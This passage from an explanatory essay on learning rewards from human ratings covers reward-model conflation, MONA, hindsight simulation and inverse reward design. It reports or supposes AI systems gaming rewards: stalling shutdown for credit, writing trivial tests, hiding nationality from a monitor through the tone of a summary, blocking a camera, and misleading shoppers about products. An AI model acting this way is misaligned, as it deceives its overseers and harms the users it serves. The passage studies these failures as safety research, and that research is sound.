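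Marklund and colleagues offer two hypothetical cases with higher stakes. In one, developers train an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may repeatedly wash their hands or check locks. Human therapists often expose a patient to a thought that triggers the compulsion and ask the patient to hold off, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. Suppose the developers fit a reward model to choices between transcripts of professional sessions. It will probably reward a short abstention, which is a good sign early in treatment. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the AI therapist may keep asking for one-minute abstentions and never move on to longer ones.

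The other case concerns shutdown. Marklund and colleagues describe a system that people want to shut down, with a reward model that gives credit for steps towards shutdown. The system then has a reason to keep taking such steps without ever completing the process, since shutting down would end the credit. This differs from the familiar argument that an AI system may resist being switched off because it can't achieve most goals once it is off.

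The therapist case seems more realistic than the shutdown case, because its goal is ordinary and its early steps are easy to repeat. The shutdown case requires a reward model that has learned to value partial progress towards shutdown, and a system that can repeat that progress or undo it. Nobody has tested either case in an experiment.

Marklund and colleagues say their theorem applies only to the three-state example. They leave a general theorem for environments with the two features to future work, and they expect real reward models will rarely be the exact blend of reward and value that their definition requires. A real model might overvalue some means and ignore others, so a measured 7% wouldn't mean the same thing as 7% in the table. The example proves that a small error can be enough, but it doesn't show how often real tasks are this fragile.

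### Short horizons and close monitoring

One reason for optimism is that the agent gets stuck only because it adds up scores over time. With complete conflation, an agent that looks only at the score of the next state behaves perfectly. It leaves the common state when it can, because 18.627 is more than 0, and then moves on to the goal, because 19.814 is more than 18.627. With the true reward, the same agent would never leave the common state, because it would count the penalty of 1 in the intermediate state but not the reward of 20 that follows.

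This protection disappears quickly if the scores are mostly value. With complete conflation and a discount factor of γ, staying in the intermediate state forever is worth 18.627 / (1 − γ), while moving on is worth 19.814 plus very little in the near future. Staying is worth more once γ is above about 0.06, so even an agent that discounts the second step to a tenth of its full weight will get stuck.

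With 7% conflation, however, the agent earns only 0.374 per step by staying, which takes many steps to outweigh a score of nearly 20 at the goal. The agent gets stuck only if γ is above about 0.991, which corresponds to a planning horizon of more than roughly 110 steps. A moderately short horizon therefore protects well against slight conflation but hardly at all against severe conflation. Engineers who don't know the degree of conflation can't tell how short the horizon has to be, and shortening it also makes the agent less able to pursue distant goals.

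Monitoring is the other obvious protection. A video-game agent that never comes down from a ladder is easy to notice, and Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-meaning provider would fix the AI therapist after noticing what it was doing. They worry that the provider would fix only one misplaced reward at a time. If the reward model also rewards, for example, getting the patient to describe a fear, the repaired system may optimise for that instead.

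The problem may also take a while to notice. In the three-state example, an agent following the best policy has a 60% chance of still being in the common state after 50 steps, so a supervisor who watches for that long will often see no success even when nothing is wrong. The misaligned agent, meanwhile, will appear to be one step from the goal. The therapist's sessions could look just as promising, since each would resemble the start of a competent course of treatment. A supervisor would have to measure how many patients recover, which takes longer and costs more than reading transcripts.

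Collecting more ratings while the agent trains may help if it changes what raters expect the agent to do. If they still assume that the agent will soon move to the goal, new comparisons will give the same scores as before, since the theorem about fitting already allows for unlimited data. But raters who have watched the agent stay in the intermediate state may stop expecting it to move. They would then have less reason to rate that state highly, and the learned reward for staying there should fall. MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with the virtual dog suggests that people take a learner's habits into account. The correction might not last, though, because raters could become optimistic again once the agent started reaching the goal.

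## Choosing what to ask raters and how to use the answer

An agent trained on ratings always relies on a forecast of what its actions will lead to, whether its own, the raters', or both. The agent that stayed at the top of a ladder probably used both at once, so engineers have to choose one.

### The agent's forecast or the rater's

The main reason to rely on the agent's forecasts is that they may be better than people's. No rater would have given AlphaGo's move 37 a high score in advance. An agent that makes its own forecasts can also change its plans when the facts change, whereas raters would have to score everything again. And an agent can influence the forecasts of the people who rate it, for example by making them too optimistic about its advice.

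*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues for relying on the rater. It points out that AlphaGo's move 37 turned out well because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a reward function might be wrong, a plan that baffles experts could be brilliant or could be exploiting a mistake in the reward, and people can't reliably tell which. If the agent gets credit only for steps whose purpose an overseer can see, training gives it no incentive to learn either kind of plan.

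The choice therefore depends on whether engineers trust their reward function or their raters' foresight more. It also determines how the agent should use the scores. An agent that uses intrinsic rewards has to plan far ahead, because if it considered only the next step, it would refuse every vaccination. Advantages and approval scores already reflect future consequences, so the agent should simply pick the highest-scoring action at each step.

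A score that mixes intrinsic and situational value misleads both kinds of agent. In the vaccination example, protection from the flu was worth 6. Suppose a learned score counts half of that. An injection with an intrinsic value of −4 is worth having, since −4 + 6 = 2, but it scores −4 + 3 = −1, so an agent that follows the score turns it down. An injection with an intrinsic value of −8 isn't worth having, since −8 + 6 = −2, and it scores −8 + 3 = −5. An agent that plans ahead adds −2 for the flu it still expects after the injection, which gives −7, and chooses the injection because doing nothing comes to −8.

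Giving the future half its usual weight would correct both mistakes only if engineers knew that the score included exactly half of every benefit. Otherwise, they have to separate the two parts before using the score.

### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues propose a method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), in which all the foresight comes from an overseer. For each action, the agent receives

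reward for the step = immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training maximises the sum of reward and approval for the current step and ignores later rewards, which is the same as setting the discount factor to 0. The agent can still carry out a long plan, provided the overseer recognises each step as useful.

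MONA targets tricks that need at least two steps, where the first step makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning lets the later reward encourage the first step, and MONA prevents this even if nobody notices the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program. It earned up to 1 point for valid, correct tests and up to 1 for a program that passed them. Over ten training runs, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

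In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. The researchers created synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and in all five runs of each method the penalty stayed below 0.002 out of a possible 1.

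The model trained with the ordinary method nevertheless learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher sceptically. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same. The MONA model performed about as well as a model can without using nationality.

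The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one run, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid what it was doing.

The last setting was a small grid where an agent earned 1 for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. The task ended when a camera detected a block going in, but the agent could obstruct the camera and push in two. If pushing in one block takes 10 steps and obstructing the camera to push in two takes 30 (invented numbers), the agent earns 0.9 the first way and 1.7 the second, so an agent that maximises its total reward obstructs the camera. Agents trained with MONA didn't learn to do this, but agents with longer horizons did. When the researchers made the approval less accurate,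 the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with very inaccurate approval, agents with some horizons did well without obstructing the camera.

These are small tasks built to show the problem, and the two that use language models have only two steps each. In the programming task, the researchers also told the model to program badly at first so that training had something to improve.

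The approval has to be a prediction and can't depend on what happens. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model make the final decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The trained model soon learned to use its tone to influence the frozen one. This requirement also rules out the step labels in *Math-Shepherd*, which came from finishing each solution eight times.

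Engineers must decide who makes the prediction. An overseer could approve only steps that would help her finish the task herself, which is very safe but restrictive. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for her to judge how useful a step is if the agent carries on from there. She could also consult a prediction market, whose traders might recognise cleverer plans. But if the traders noticed a hidden nationality, they might predict a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the trick.

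Almost by definition, MONA gets less measured reward than the ordinary method, and it would probably never have found move 37. It also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and better monitoring seemed to be enough. They developed it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

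### Keeping forecasts out of the ratings

Engineers who prefer to rely on the agent's forecast need ratings that don't include the rater's own forecast. They could get them by asking raters to compare segments that end in the same state. For example, they could show one person getting the flu injection and another getting the nasal spray, with both equally protected afterwards. The rater's forecast is then the same for both people, so her choice depends only on the injection's sting.

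This works only if the rater believes the endings are the same. If she doubts that the spray works, she will see one protected person and one unprotected person, and her forecast will affect her choice again.

If chance plays no part, matching the starting states too makes this work for raters who judge by regret. Engineers can't tell from these pairs whether a rater values progress for its own sake, but the agent can find the best behaviour without that information.

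The main drawback is that engineers need control over how segments end, which usually requires a simulator. Some important comparisons are also impossible to arrange. For example, if one short clip shows a patient dying and another shows a patient recovering, the two clips cannot end in the same state.

In such cases, engineers can fit the reward and the forecast separately, as Marklund and Van Roy propose, although this needs far more data. They can also fit both kinds of pairs together in one data set, using matched endings wherever they can get them.

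An easier option is to change the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a control group "Which path do you prefer?" The first wording brought choices closer to partial return, by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" brought them closer to regret, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Each group had only nine people.

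Raters may not interpret a question as engineers intend. In a version of the game that involved chance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up. The question significantly shifted choices towards regret instead. Engineers should therefore test a question in a game whose true rewards they know, and record which question produced each rating.

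Researchers might also ask raters more than one kind of question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that judgements of outcomes could show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while judgements of decisions could show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

### Rating after the consequences

Raters don't have to forecast consequences that they have already seen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this idea in *RLHS*, using chatbots that give advice. Training a chatbot on how satisfied shoppers are at the end of a conversation rewards it for making them expect too much. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot says that two of the three models have it when none of them does.

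In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets the customer's needs. The rater then scores the conversation knowing the simulated result. False claims about the television no longer raise the chatbot's score, because the result depends on the television's real features.

For each of three advice tasks, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons, with a language model playing both the customer and the rater. They then asked 200 people to each shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Utility was −1 for a purchase that didn't meet the person's needs and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying 500 when 400 would have been enough gave 0.8.

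| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned the outcome, they were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so immediate ratings would not have revealed the difference. Both chatbots learned directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In simulated tests with a reward model, training on immediate ratings also pushed true utility below zero, while training on hindsight ratings raised it above zero.

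This is good evidence for hindsight in simple purchases, where one decision leads to an easily checked result. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. Engineers could wait for the real consequences, but that takes longer and may expose people to harm.

A hindsight rating of a conversation also isn't an intrinsic value, because it includes what the advice led to. Such a rating is fine for a chatbot that receives one score per conversation. For an agent that plans ahead, engineers should attach the rating to the outcome, such as owning an unsuitable television, rather than to the conversation, and let the agent work out which advice leads to that outcome.

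Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight because it gives an agent a reason to arrange outcomes that look good, as in the loan variant with the frozen model. They would keep the overseer's foresight and deal with flattery in other ways. But the two experiments differ in how well the outcome measures what people want. Whether the television has the right resolution is a matter of fact. In the loan data, the supposedly correct decisions depended on nationality, so checking the outcome rewarded what the engineers wanted to prevent. Hindsight is more suitable when the result is easy to check and how the agent achieved it doesn't matter much.

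### Treating a reward as evidence

Engineers may already have a reward function that someone wrote for different circumstances. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats that function as evidence about the designer's goal. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and drive on dirt rather than grass. She never considers lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary score.

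The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind:

P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ e^(β × true return in that environment)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", the true return is the expected return of the behaviour that the written reward produces, and β measures how good a designer Alice is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer what she probably wants from what she wrote. Her environment contained no lava, so she would have been equally likely to write the same function whether she hated lava or didn't mind it, and the robot stays uncertain about which is true.

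Suppose the written function scores each cell of dirt −1 and scores lava the same way. A direct route crosses four cells of dirt and two of lava, while a detour crosses ten cells of dirt. The function scores the direct route −6 and the detour −10, so a robot that takes it literally drives through the lava. If the true score for lava is −50 per cell, the direct route is worth −104. A robot that maximizes its expected score will take the detour if it gives this possibility a probability above about 4%. A robot that judges each route by its worst case will take the detour even if the probability is lower.

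*Inverse Reward Design* combines this kind of inference with cautious planning. In small grid tests, the robot avoided lava even when Alice hadn't built a lava detector. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions another form of caution, comparing each state's reward with that of a reference point.

The same reasoning could help with rewards for means. If Alice rewarded the robot for reaching a door because the target was behind it, her reward function would be evidence that reaching the door was useful in that building. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward function doesn't have to be one the designer could have written. The robot could therefore consider that Alice might care only about the target, even if she could write rewards only for doors.

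To use the method, engineers have to know which environment the designer had in mind and supply a set of possible goals. The exact calculation also requires solving a planning problem for every reward function the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. A cautious robot will avoid new terrain even when it is safe, unless it can ask someone.

### A medical test that stops working

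Suppose raters praise an assistant for booking a medical test. The test is slightly unpleasant, with an intrinsic value of −1. One patient in ten has the disease it detects, which has a value of −40 if doctors treat it early and −100 if late. The expected total is −1 + 0.1 × −40 = −5 with the test and 0.1 × −100 = −10 without it. The raters therefore give the booking a score of 5, the difference between the two totals.

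Then the disease changes and the test can no longer detect it. The expected total with the test falls to −1 − 10 = −11, so patients are now better off without the test.

If engineers have treated the 5 as the intrinsic value of a booking, the assistant calculates 5 − 10 = −5 with the test and −10 without it, so it keeps booking. It also has a reason to book the same patient again next week for another 5, as it did even when the test worked.

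If engineers have instead recovered the intrinsic values of the test and the disease, the assistant compares −11 with −10 and stops booking the test as soon as it learns that the test is useless. It might stop before the raters know, and it has a reason to look for a better test. But if its information is out of date, it will keep booking the test.

Engineers could also treat the praise as a judgement of the decision, so that booking scores 0 and not booking scores −5. The assistant then books only one test per patient, as long as the raters also marked down unnecessary repeat tests. But it keeps booking that test until raters judge the decision again, after which booking scores −1 and not booking scores 0.

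Under MONA, the assistant stops when its overseer learns that the test is useless and withdraws her approval. If the assistant finds out first, training gives it no reason to stop on its own. Engineers can let it explain its actions before the overseer scores them, so that it could tell her the test is useless. Farquhar and colleagues warn that these explanations can also make single-step tricks more likely.

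Hindsight ratings help if the simulation includes the change in the disease, because raters then see patients whose illness the test missed and rate the booking lower. If the simulation is out of date, raters see early treatment that would no longer happen and keep rating the assistant highly.

An assistant that treats the old praise as evidence has to consider at least two explanations: the patient wants early treatment, or she wants tests for their own sake. Booking the useless test adds −1 under the first explanation and 5 under the second. If both are equally likely, booking adds 2 on average, so an assistant that goes by the average keeps booking, while one that plans for the worst case doesn't. Asking the patient would be better than either approach.

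Her answer might change later. Suppose being tested gives her peace of mind worth 3, which makes the test worth 2 to her even if it never leads to treatment. Once she learns that the test is useless, the peace of mind disappears and the test is worth −1 again. Engineers could represent this by making the reward depend on whether she believes the test works. But an assistant that maximised this reward would have a reason not to tell her that the test is useless.
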